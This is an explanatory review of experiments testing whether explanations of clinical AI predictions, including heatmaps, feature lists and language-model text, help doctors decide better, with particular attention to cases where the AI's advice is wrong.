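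In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis. Depending on the case, a doctor saw only the patient's data, the doses that other doctors had given similar patients, an AI's suggested doses, or the AI's doses with a real explanation that gave little detail. Compared with seeing only the data, seeing other doctors' doses shifted the chosen fluid dose by 70 millilitres an hour, seeing the AI's doses shifted it by 90, and seeing the AI's doses with the explanation shifted it by 85. The shift in the dose of the blood pressure drug was the same with and without the explanation.

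The AI in this experiment sorts patients into 750 groups and suggests a dose for each group. The explanation listed the five features on which the patient was most typical of her group. From this list, the doctor could learn why the AI had put the patient in that group, but not why patients in that group should get that dose, which is surely what a prescriber wants to know. Several doctors also found the listed features physiologically implausible.

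Nobody knows the right dose for these patients, so the study measured how much doctors were influenced, not whether their decisions were accurate. Even if the explanation had persuaded doctors to follow the AI more closely, that would not have shown that the explanation helped anyone.

All three explanations had obvious weaknesses, and a better one might help more. But these three studies are the evidence hospitals have on the effect of adding an explanation to a prediction, and none of them found a clear benefit.

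### Whether clinicians know what influences them

Two studies disagree on whether clinicians can tell which explanations help them. If they can, hospitals could ask them. In the study by Nagendran and colleagues, doctors rated the explanations low, at about 2 out of 5, and a doctor's rating did not predict how closely her doses matched the AI's. In the study by Nicolson and colleagues, errors tended to fall among clinicians who called the explanations helpful, with a correlation of −0.74 between the rating and the change in error.

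The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Nagendran and colleagues compared ratings with the distance between the doctor's dose and the AI's. A doctor who would have chosen the AI's dose anyway counts as close to it, even if she never looked at the explanation. Nicolson and colleagues compared ratings with the change in each person's error after seeing the explanation, which is closer to measuring whether it helped. An explanation might help a doctor by persuading her either to follow good advice or to ignore bad advice, so the two measures can diverge.

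The smaller study deserves less confidence, however. With only ten people, a correlation of −0.74 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to −0.9. Nicolson and colleagues also tested many other characteristics, including age, experience and attitudes to AI, but only opinions about the explanations predicted who would benefit, so a hospital could not have identified those people beforehand. It might let clinicians try the explanations and then decide whether to switch them off, but the evidence that clinicians can judge whether the explanations help them comes from only ten people.

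Other findings make self-reports look worse. Months after the Vienna experiment, physicians who remembered the two systems rated their trust in the one with the random graphic at 7 out of 10 and in the other at 4, although the one with the random graphic had influenced them no more. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a study of neurologists by Gombolay and colleagues, clinicians who found the explanations clearer performed worse. The physicians in Vienna did seem to know how much the advice itself had influenced them, since their own assessments of its influence had a correlation of 0.81 with their weight of advice. Judging what an explanation adds to that advice is probably harder.

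### When the advice is wrong

In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether explanations protect clinicians from biased AI. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the experiment. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They used a patient's history, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray to judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the patient's respiratory failure.

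Each clinician first assessed two patients without AI and then six with it. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model, and three came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, such as one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. All the clinicians saw the predictions, and half also saw heatmaps of the X-ray regions that the model had used. The final case came with advice from a hypothetical colleague, according to MDedge, a medical news site.

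| | Change in diagnostic accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 points |
| Standard model, prediction and heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 points |
| Biased model, prediction and heatmap | −9.1 points |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy much more than the standard model raised it. Heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 lost points, with a 95% interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The experiment is therefore consistent with a moderate benefit, but it rules out heatmaps restoring clinicians to their normal accuracy.

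Some of these heatmaps revealed the model's fault about as clearly as an explanation can. The model that relied on age had picked up signs of age in the X-ray, including low bone density, so its heatmaps highlighted bone and left the lungs unmarked. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. US regulators have asked developers to make a model's logic transparent so that clinicians can review it, but the clinicians in this experiment had that opportunity and mostly missed the fault.

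*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) tested lists of features, which are closer to what the ward model would show. The researchers asked 220 clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five specialists in psychiatric drugs had scored each drug for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best one (1). Each clinician made five choices without AI and 12 with a recommendation, which was wrong in four cases. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and told the clinicians that each came from a different model so that they would not learn to trust or distrust a single system.

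Some recommendations came with no explanation, and others came with a placebo, a sentence saying that the recommendation used the patient's diagnosis codes. A third group came with a list of four features of the patient's history, and a fourth came with prescribing rules, such as a preference for sedating drugs in patients who can't sleep. Clinicians scored 0.357 on average without any recommendation.

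| Explanation | Score with a right recommendation | Score with a wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| List of features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians scored lowest when a wrong recommendation came with a feature list, and only that score was significantly below 0.357. The gap between 0.262 with the list and 0.298 with no explanation could be due to chance, so the data don't establish that the list made wrong advice more dangerous. They do show that clinicians were still misled by bad advice when they had the list. Among the wrong recommendations, those explained with prescribing rules led to the highest score, perhaps because a rule gives the doctor a reason she can check against the drug, but that difference may also be due to chance.

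Correct recommendations hardly helped either. Clinicians would have scored 0.667 if they had accepted every recommendation, right or wrong, but they scored 0.356 with the recommendations, the same as without them. Clinicians who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% among those who knew nothing about it. The more familiar clinicians also rated the recommendations as more useful and were more confident, but they chose worse drugs, which is another reason to distrust ratings of usefulness.

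The most encouraging experiment tested only correct advice. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists and other physicians chest X-rays with a diagnosis attached. Some X-rays also had marks showing where the abnormality was. The marks improved accuracy by 5.66% among emergency and internal medicine physicians. The 3.41% improvement among radiologists could have been due to chance.

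A physician who agreed with all the advice in this experiment would have had a perfect score, so the benefit for non-specialists doesn't show how the marks affect physicians when the advice is wrong. The marks may have helped these physicians see the abnormality, or they may only have made the advice more convincing. The persuasive explanation in the earlier example produced the same kind of gain. The results also don't show that non-specialists benefit more than radiologists, because the same underlying effect can produce a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other. On the hardest X-ray, the marks seemed to help the radiologists considerably as well.

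Clinicians in other studies accepted much of the wrong advice they received. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants reported trusting incorrect recommendations less than correct ones, but they still accepted half of the incorrect ones and rejected about one in six of the correct ones. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. Physicians in the X-ray experiment that compared boxes with prototype images also tended to accept wrong advice, though all of them saw some explanation.

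Experienced doctors can do much better than the AI advising them. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 US critical care physicians six difficult cases and deliberately used an AI whose advice was often poor for such patients. Physicians who saw its plain recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the advice. Physicians who saw less prescriptive advice, which left more of the reasoning to them, chose the best treatment in 42.9%.

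Sivaraman and colleagues think that physicians reconsidered the case when they disagreed with a recommendation. If so, a recommendation alone can make a doctor think, and adding information to it won't necessarily make her think harder. But these physicians were specialists deciding cases in their own field, and a doctor called to a surgical ward at night may have much less experience with the problem she faces.

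### Why a list of features seldom exposes an error

Each line in a feature list is usually true. The woman on the ward is breathing 26 times a minute, she needs oxygen, and her blood pressure has fallen. A doctor can confirm all of this at the bedside even if the model's 40% prediction is badly wrong. The model may give a fact the wrong weight or lack information, such as a late painkiller. Checking the list can catch a wrong measurement, but few other kinds of error.

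An explanation can reveal a wrong prediction only if it tends to look different when the prediction is wrong. Suppose a model is right for 80 of 100 patients, and the explanation looks odd to the doctor for 30% of the wrong predictions and 10% of the right ones.

| | Explanation looks odd | Explanation looks sensible |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction wrong (20 patients) | 6 | 14 |
| Prediction right (80 patients) | 8 | 72 |

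A doctor who distrusts every odd explanation will catch 6 errors and miss 14, and she will also doubt 8 correct predictions. The model is right in 8 of the 14 predictions with odd explanations, or 57%, so the warning is useful only if she would be right more often than that on her own. A sensible-looking explanation raises the chance that the prediction is right only from 80% to 84%, so it should barely reassure her, but it may reassure her far more than it should.

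The form of the explanation also affects whether doctors can notice a model's bias. Jabbour's biased model produced heatmaps that highlighted bone, which looked wrong for pneumonia. A feature list for the same model would have put "age over 80" at the top, which most doctors would have found reasonable because pneumonia is common in old people.

The clinician also sees too few cases. In the wolf and husky experiment, students looked at ten predictions side by side and could notice that snow kept coming up. Jabbour's clinicians each saw three biased predictions, mixed with standard ones, and had to diagnose a sick patient each time. An AI expert with 500 of those heatmaps would probably spot the pattern within minutes. Jabbour points out that clinicians must understand both the explanation and what it implies about the model, and the second is difficult without other cases to compare. Looking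 for faults in the model is a job for the AI expert before release, and these results give a hospital little reason to rely on the bedside doctor for it.

Some evidence suggests that explanations do help clinicians. Gambetti and colleagues describe an experiment by Ellenrieder and colleagues in which radiologists worked with either a good or a poor AI system. Radiologists who used the poor system learned false lessons about how to read the images, and explanations reduced this effect. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review, includes a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. The review also reports over-reliance in other studies, particularly when explanations seemed very reassuring or time was short, both of which are common on a ward.

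### How strong this evidence is

Results tend to be more favourable to explanations when researchers ask clinicians for their opinions. Gambetti and colleagues reviewed 31 studies that tested explained AI with clinicians, and classed the clinicians' perceptions as positive in 20, neutral in 11 and negative in none. The median study had about 16 participants, and only nine had 30 or more.

Most of these 20 positive results are not evidence that clinicians decide better. The largest study in the survey, by Chanda and colleagues, tested heatmaps for diagnosing melanoma with 116 clinicians. The survey counts it as positive, although the heatmaps increased confidence and trust without significantly improving accuracy, which is a doubtful benefit for patients. In a cardiology study by Matthiesen and colleagues, which the survey counts as neutral, explanations also made clinicians more confident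 without changing their decisions.

A few of the 31 surveyed studies did measure performance. Brennan and colleagues found that physicians assessed the risks of surgery better after seeing a model's predictions with the three main contributing features. They compared these assessments with the physicians' earlier ones, so the improvement may have come entirely from the predictions rather than the features. The survey includes none of the experiments by Nicolson, Laxar, Nagendran, Jabbour, Jacobs and Gaube, which shows how much a review's conclusion depends on its search terms and the journals it covers.

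In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) included only studies with at least 30 clinicians and found 45. Of the 13 that tested how explanations affect performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. In two others, explanations of wrong advice reduced clinicians' trust.

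A count like this gives every study equal weight, although the studies differ in their tasks, their explanations and how often the AI's advice was wrong. Jackson and colleagues also count anything meant to explain, support or clarify the AI's decision as an explanation, so the 13 studies don't all test feature attributions. Even so, a large and general benefit would probably have produced a more lopsided count. The results fit better with an effect that is small on average and depends heavily on the circumstances.

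The other weakness is a lack of realism. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and 12 used a simulated AI whose advice the researchers controlled. Researchers need that control to test wrong advice, since they could not ethically give harmful recommendations for real patients. But clinicians working from a written case can't examine the patient or ask a colleague, and they face no consequences if they are wrong.

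Simulations in which doctors can move around a room are a compromise between questionnaires and real care. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), physicians reviewed the data and examined a mannequin before an experimenter playing the bedside nurse asked for a prescription. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) used a simulation that mixed safe and unsafe AI suggestions, and physicians changed their prescriptions in 46% of 228 trials after seeing the AI's advice. Evidently, AI can influence physicians' decisions outside questionnaires too.

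Trials with live patients are starting to appear, but they mostly test the prediction rather than the explanation. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) reports a trial on general hospital wards of a model that uses only four vital signs. The results suggest that replacing a conventional warning score with the model may improve patients' outcomes without extra staff. The trial was not randomized, so other differences between the groups of patients could account for some of the improvement. The researchers examined explainability only in a later analysis, so the trial did not test whether explanations contributed. If anything, it modestly supports the view that clinicians need an accurate risk score and a clear response to it.

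In the largest recent project, Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026, *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*) built models that predict how patients with advanced lung cancer will respond to immunotherapy. Physicians predicted outcomes better with the model's predictions and SHAP explanations than without AI, but this study also had no condition with the prediction alone. The prospective validation now under way in more than 2,000 patients would be a good opportunity to show some physicians the prediction without its explanation.

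Predictions don't always change care. Jackson and colleagues cite studies of deployed systems in which clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their first judgment, and patients' outcomes stayed the same. An explanation might help in those cases by giving a sceptical doctor a reason to reconsider. Experiments so far give this idea only weak support, but they haven't tested it well, because few look separately at cases where a good model and a doctor disagree.

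Testing an explanation's effect on patients would take a very large trial. Suppose 10% of the patients who trigger a ward alert die, and adding an explanation would lower this to 9%. A trial would need about 13,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if it randomized whole wards instead of patients. A hospital could more realistically show the explanation in a random selection of its alerts, and measure how soon a doctor examines the patient and how often intensive care accepts the referral. This would test the explanation on real decisions, and the hospital would not have to give anyone deliberately wrong advice, because a working model already makes enough mistakes.

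## Using explanations written by language models

Many clinicians prefer written reasons to a chart, and a language model can write them for any prediction within seconds. There are two ways to do this. In the first, another model makes the prediction and the language model justifies it afterwards. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with photographs of skin conditions. A classifier chose the diagnosis, and the researchers instructed GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, to explain that diagnosis and not to make its own.

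In the second, the language model makes the diagnosis itself and explains its reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 to diagnose patients from a short case description and a CT or MRI scan, and to explain its answer step by step, a format researchers call chain of thought.

The results of the two experiments seem to conflict, because physicians in the first gained least from the written explanations, while radiologists in the second did best with them.

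### Whether the text describes the model

Suppose a hospital asks a language model to justify the 40% risk for the woman on the surgical ward. It will probably mention her fast breathing, her oxygen and her falling blood pressure. If asked to justify a 5% risk for the same woman, it could mention her normal heart rate and add that pain often makes patients breathe fast after an operation. Both answers would be medically reasonable, but neither would depend on how the ward model calculated the risk.

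In the skin experiment, GPT-4V likewise received the photograph and the diagnosis but no information about the classifier's calculation. If the researchers had replaced the classifier with one that had random weights but happened to give the same diagnosis, GPT-4V would have received the same input and written much the same text. Its explanation could match the real reasons for the classifier's diagnosis only by luck, or because both models had learned the same medical signs.

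In one case, the classifier mistook a harmless but irregular mole for melanoma. GPT-4V's text described a mismatch between the two halves of the mole, a standard warning sign. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented signs. More often, it cited criteria that were only partly present or hard to see in the photograph, and readers have more trouble catching these errors than invented signs.

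Even when a language model explains its own diagnosis, its text isn't a record of how it calculated that diagnosis. The calculation takes place in the network's numerical layers, and the text is one of the outputs. Reasoning written before the answer can influence the answer, because the model processes that reasoning while producing it. In the example that Spitzer and colleagues print, however, GPT-4 named metastatic eye cancer in its first sentence and listed the supporting findings afterwards. A language model writes its text in order, so the written list can't have contributed to the diagnosis.

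Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which language models' explanations did not faithfully reflect how the models made their decisions, and they accept that such explanations do little to help verify a model's reasoning. GPT-4 also sometimes gave them the right diagnosis with an incorrect explanation. Readers can't tell from the text alone whether GPT-4 reached the diagnosis by chance through flawed reasoning or in some other way.

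LIME can also misdescribe a model, but an AI expert can use $R^2$ to measure how badly. A paragraph of prose makes no predictions, so it has no $R^2$, and the expert has to test each claim separately. If GPT-4 attributes a diagnosis of cancer to masses in the liver, the expert can delete the masses from the case description and see whether the diagnosis changes. The expert can also add a misleading hint, such as a note that a colleague suspects lymphoma. If the diagnosis changes to lymphoma and the explanation never mentions the note, the explanation has left out a real reason.

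Written reasoning is therefore a risky tool for finding shortcuts. An expert could search 500 explanations for the hospital's name in minutes, and a match would be a useful lead. But if the name never appeared, the model could still have used it.

### Four kinds of help with skin conditions

An unfaithful explanation might still help someone make a better decision, for example by drawing attention to a sign they had missed. Xu and colleagues tested this in experiments published in *Nature Medicine* on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

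In the first experiment, 623 lay people judged whether moles were melanoma or harmless. Each saw 12 photographs, and the classifier was right about ten of them. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of help, all of which included the classifier's prediction. One group saw the prediction with only a confidence level, while the others also saw a heatmap, three similar images with the same diagnosis, or text written by GPT-4V. Without help, people were right 69.7% of the time.

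| Kind of help | Change in accuracy overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence level only | +4.8 points | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Text from GPT-4V | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The more a kind of help improved accuracy when the AI was right, the more it lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong. Explanations that were merely persuasive would produce this pattern. Text explanations did better overall because the AI was right five times out of six. If these effects stayed the same with a worse classifier, text would beat the prediction alone as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

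Three dermatologists also rated the explanations. When the AI was right but its explanation was rated poor, people with text still did about 12 points better than people with heatmaps, so lay people apparently found even poor text convincing.

The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, without the patient's age or history. The AI correctly diagnosed roughly 79% of the photographs. Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct 11.5% of the time, and at least one of their diagnoses was correct 16.1% of the time. AI advice raised these figures by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points.

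Accuracy for the first diagnosis rose by 25.8 points with the prediction and confidence level alone and by 17.7 points with GPT-4V's text, the smallest gain of the four. This 8.1-point difference could easily be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from 20.7 points worse with text to 4.4 points better. Zewe's MIT news report on the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, states that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone but omits this uncertainty. The result gives reason to doubt that text like this greatly improves physicians' diagnoses, but it doesn't show that text makes them worse.

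The physicians also made poor use of the AI's good advice. Even with its help, their first diagnosis was right only about a third of the time, less than half as often as the AI's. Their accuracy across all three diagnoses rose twice as much as the accuracy of their first, so they often seem to have listed the AI's suggestion second or third.

### How resilient the physicians were

Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by about 2 points at most, whichever kind of help they had, while the lay people's accuracy fell by 15 to 21 points.

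But the lay people's accuracy could fall by about 70 points, and the physicians' by only 11.5. A physician who switches from eczema to the AI's wrong suggestion of Lyme disease has followed bad advice, but her score stays the same if eczema was also wrong. There were about 96 wrong predictions for each kind of help, and the physicians might have diagnosed 11 of those cases correctly on their own. If they had abandoned half of their correct answers, the loss of five or six would be hard to distinguish from chance. A better measure of resistance would be how often physicians typed the AI's wrong diagnosis.

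The study's measure of deference has the same weakness. It classes a person as deferential if she got wrong every case that the AI got wrong. With two or three such cases, a physician who ignores the AI and is right 11.5% of the time has about a 74% chance of getting them all wrong and being classed as deferential. A lay person who ignores the AI and is right 70% of the time has only a 9% chance. For the physicians, the label reflects a lack of skill at this task at least as much as deference.

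The lay people classed as deferential had been right 65.8% of the time before they saw the AI, compared with 72.5% for the rest. Xu and colleagues infer that the people who most need help are the most easily misled. That may well be true, but the definition of deferential would produce some of this gap by itself, because less accurate people are less likely to get one of the two difficult cases right.

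The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, which is a fairer comparison. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong, and the share classed as deferential was 6.7 points higher (95% interval 0.4 to 13.0). Some of this could again reflect lower skill. Xu told Columbia DBMI that an expert can evaluate an explanation against what she already knows, while for a less experienced user the explanation may become part of the evidence. This account is sensible, but the physicians were right 11.5% of the time, so either they didn't have much relevant knowledge to check the text against or the photographs gave them too little to apply it to.

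The text more clearly helped physicians match their confidence to their accuracy. Without AI, the two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08, but the correlation was 0.49 with GPT-4V's text. When the AI was wrong, the match was still better than without AI, whereas the other kinds of help made it worse. A doctor whose confidence is low when she is likely to be wrong can refer the right patients to a dermatologist. Among lay people, the text weakened the link between confidence and accuracy when the AI was wrong.

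### Who decides first

Some of Xu's participants made their own diagnosis and then saw the AI's advice. The others saw the advice first, made a diagnosis, and then reconsidered it with the advice hidden. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups, differing by 0.5 points for lay people and 2 points for physicians, and both differences could be due to chance.

Deference was more common when participants saw the AI's answer first. The share of deferential lay people was 8.4 percentage points higher on average, but this was not significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants. The largest rise among physicians was 19 points, in the group with GPT-4V's text. With 153 physicians divided among eight combinations of help and order, that is a difference of three or four people. According to the abstract of the 2025 preprint, seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes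 when it was wrong. The data support the more cautious wording of the published abstract, that this order "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", meaning that people stick too closely to the first answer they see.

Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research that seems to recommend the reverse. In that work, suggestions improved physicians' accuracy when given before the physicians had formed a hypothesis, but did little when given later. The two findings are compatible, because early advice may have more influence. In that case, the best order depends on how often the model is better than the doctor.

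Zewe reports a proposal for combining the two, in which the doctor commits to a hypothesis before the AI suggests other conditions to consider. This would suit a dermatologist with a photograph, but it fits a ward less well, because the warning is often why the doctor comes. The woman's doctor will have heard "40%" before she reaches the bed. The hospital could still hold back the detailed reasons until the doctor has examined the patient and noted what she thinks is wrong, provided that the note takes seconds and she can skip it in an emergency. Neither experiment tested this arrangement.

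### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

Spitzer and colleagues recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 published cases, giving 2,020 assessments, and typed their answers instead of choosing from a list. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats: a short default answer, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

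| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI (95% interval) | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Ranked list, first diagnosis | 65% | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

(The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.)

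Radiologists given step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those given the short answer, with an interval from 0.3 to 14.2. This is one of the better results for explanations in medicine. However, the short answer averaged 63 words and sometimes included a brief rationale, so the experiment compared a long explanation with a short one or none.

GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 16 of the 20 cases instead of 15, so the radiologists in that group had better advice as well as more explanation. The published percentages and group sizes imply that radiologists followed about 92% of the correct diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning and 89% with the short answer. Correct diagnoses that radiologists followed made up about 74% of all assessments in the step-by-step group and 67% in the short-answer group. That gap of about 7 points accounts for the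 step-by-step group's whole advantage, and up to 4.5 points of it may come from the one extra case that GPT-4 got right.

Two further analyses by Spitzer and colleagues gave different results. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the radiologists' odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the short answer. When they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the advantage was no longer significant. In those cases, the radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with the short answer. Those percentages suggest that only about eight cases were left, nearly all with correct advice, so the second analysis could easily have missed a real effect.

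Radiologists followed far fewer of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses when it gave step-by-step reasoning than when it gave a ranked list. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists identify GPT-4's errors, but radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the short answer. LMU University Hospital's *Medical diagnoses* (2026) suggests that a list of five can give the impression of covering every possibility.

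With step-by-step reasoning, radiologists followed correct diagnoses at least as often when the explanation was incorrect (94.0%) as when it was correct (90.8%). Some had presumably reached the same diagnosis on their own and did not need to check the explanation. Still, these results fit better with the text making good advice easier to accept than with radiologists using it to catch mistakes.

### Good arguments for wrong diagnoses

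A study from Seoul National University Hospital, published in *Radiology* in August 2026, examined what happens when a language model gives a good argument for a wrong answer. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that ten readers interpreted 100 chest cases. GPT-5, given the patient's details and a radiologist's written description of the images, was right 76% of the time. GPT-4o, given the details and the images themselves, was right 27% of the time. According to RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, readers first chose a diagnosis without help and then saw one model's suggestion and rationale.

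Better rationales made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept an incorrect one (odds ratio 1.71). Greater expertise made readers less likely to accept incorrect suggestions (odds ratio 0.54). If readers accepted 40% of incorrect suggestions, for example, an odds ratio of 1.71 would raise this to 53%, and one of 0.54 would lower it to 26%.

In one case, the model wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma, a cancer of soft tissue, in a 50-year-old woman with a mass in her chest wall. Its rationale scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. In another case, the model correctly suggested mucormycosis, a fungal infection, in a man with diabetes. Three of the five readers had first chosen a different diagnosis, and all five chose mucormycosis afterwards.

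The study doesn't prove that good writing misled anyone, because the researchers did not compare rationales of different quality for the same case. A model's rationale for a wrong diagnosis can be most convincing when the case resembles that diagnosis, and readers are likely to misdiagnose such cases anyway. To separate the effect of the writing from that of the case, researchers would need to show different readers a strong and a weak rationale for the same wrong diagnosis. Still, the pattern matches the one among lay people in Xu's experiment, and here the readers were interpreting medical scans.

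### Why the results differ

Chance could explain much of the disagreement between the skin and radiology experiments. Compared with a diagnosis alone or a short answer, text changed accuracy by between −20.7 and +4.4 points in the skin experiment and between +0.3 and +14.2 points in the radiology experiment. A benefit of 2 or 3 points would fit both ranges. The experiments also measured different things. Xu's experiment used advice from the same classifier with every explanation, while Spitzer's step-by-step format came with slightly better diagnoses. Xu's experiment therefore isolates the effect of the text better, while Spitzer's shows what a hospital might gain by asking for reasoning, including the benefit of better diagnoses.

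Expertise probably matters too. The radiologists were working in their own field and had a case description to read, while the primary care physicians had only a photograph and were nearly always wrong without help. *Dermatologist like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis* (2025) also found that explanations helped specialists in their own field, raising dermatologists' balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to patients with and without the disease, by 2.8 points over AI without explanations.

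Experts may gain the least from a language model, even if they are better at giving it information and judging its answers. AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much* reports a study of brain scans in which less experienced readers gained the most from a language model and expert neuroradiologists gained little. The model was more accurate when experienced readers described the scan for it.

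The third difference is how easily a reader can check the text. Whether a mole has an irregular border is partly a matter of judgment, and someone who reads that it does may start to see it that way. Many of GPT-4's claims about the radiology cases were more definite. In the example about eye cancer, it listed masses in the liver, enlarged lymph nodes and bone lesions, all of which appear in the case description. It also listed "pathological confirmation", because surgeons had removed the eye to obtain tissue. The description contains no laboratory result, so a careful radiologist could see that nothing had been confirmed. The diagnosis was still right, so finding an error in the text doesn't show that the prediction is wrong, and checking a list of features has the same limit.

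### What a designer can use

If a language model is used to explain the ward model's prediction, the designer should give it the SHAP attributions and ask it only to put them into words, rather than have it guess the reasons from the patient's record and the 40%. The text is then as faithful as the attributions. Software should compare every feature, reading and direction in the text with the attributions and discard the text if anything differs. To show three reasons on a ward screen, though, a sentence template would be safer and would probably read just as well.

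When a language model makes its own diagnosis, its explanation isn't based on such a table, so the designer has to make the text easy to check. The designer could link each reason to a line in the record or a place on the scan, and could also require the model to list findings that don't fit its diagnosis. Xu and colleagues suggest showing a short rationale for routine cases, and adding similar images or conflicting features when the clinician's first diagnosis differs from the AI's. They also acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone. Designers can easily change the tone of a prompt, but they need to test the effect with wrong diagnoses as well as right ones.

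A hospital can run a cheap version of this test before any clinician uses the text on a patient. The hospital takes past cases with known outcomes and has the language model write an argument for the correct diagnosis in half and for a plausible wrong one in the other half. Clinicians then read each argument alongside the case and estimate how likely the diagnosis is to be correct. If they rate the two sets about equally, the text does not help them decide when to trust the AI, even if they like reading it.

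## Deciding what to give each reader

Once a hospital has tested its model and the explanations, it has to decide what to show each reader. This is easy to settle for the AI expert, who needs the validation results, the code and as many local explanations as she can use. What to show clinicians is disputed. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI has to be explainable and found no consensus and no trend in either direction. The hospital could show clinicians only the validated model's prediction, replace the model with one they can interpret, attach an explanation to every prediction, or provide an explanation when a clinician asks.

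### A validated number and a statement of its limits

Blackman and Veerapen treat a 2019 article by London as the leading argument for putting accuracy first. Doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work, because trials have shown that the treatments are effective. A less accurate test causes avoidable illness and death, however well people understand it.

Blackman and Veerapen conclude that explainability is not practically, ethically or legally necessary, as long as a clinician weighs the model's output along with everything else she knows. They object to black boxes that make decisions on their own, and they criticize many defenders of explainability for treating every use of a black box as if it were automated. A hospital could agree that explanations aren't necessary and still find them useful.

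Blackman and Veerapen's review includes the objection that the comparison with drugs fails because a model's accuracy depends much more on local conditions. For example, a model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed expert ophthalmologists during its development, but could not grade many images at a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. Blackman and Veerapen answer that clinicians can judge this kind of risk from how developers built and tested a model, and that a wrong prediction can come with a sensible explanation. They seem to be right in the Thai case, where a warning that the photograph was too dark would have helped more than a heatmap of it.

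In a 2021 article that called current methods a "false hope", Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam objected specifically to explaining individual predictions. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) summarise the argument in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*: explanation methods can be useful for understanding a model in general, but a user often can't tell whether the explanation of a single prediction is sensible, and falls back on intuition.

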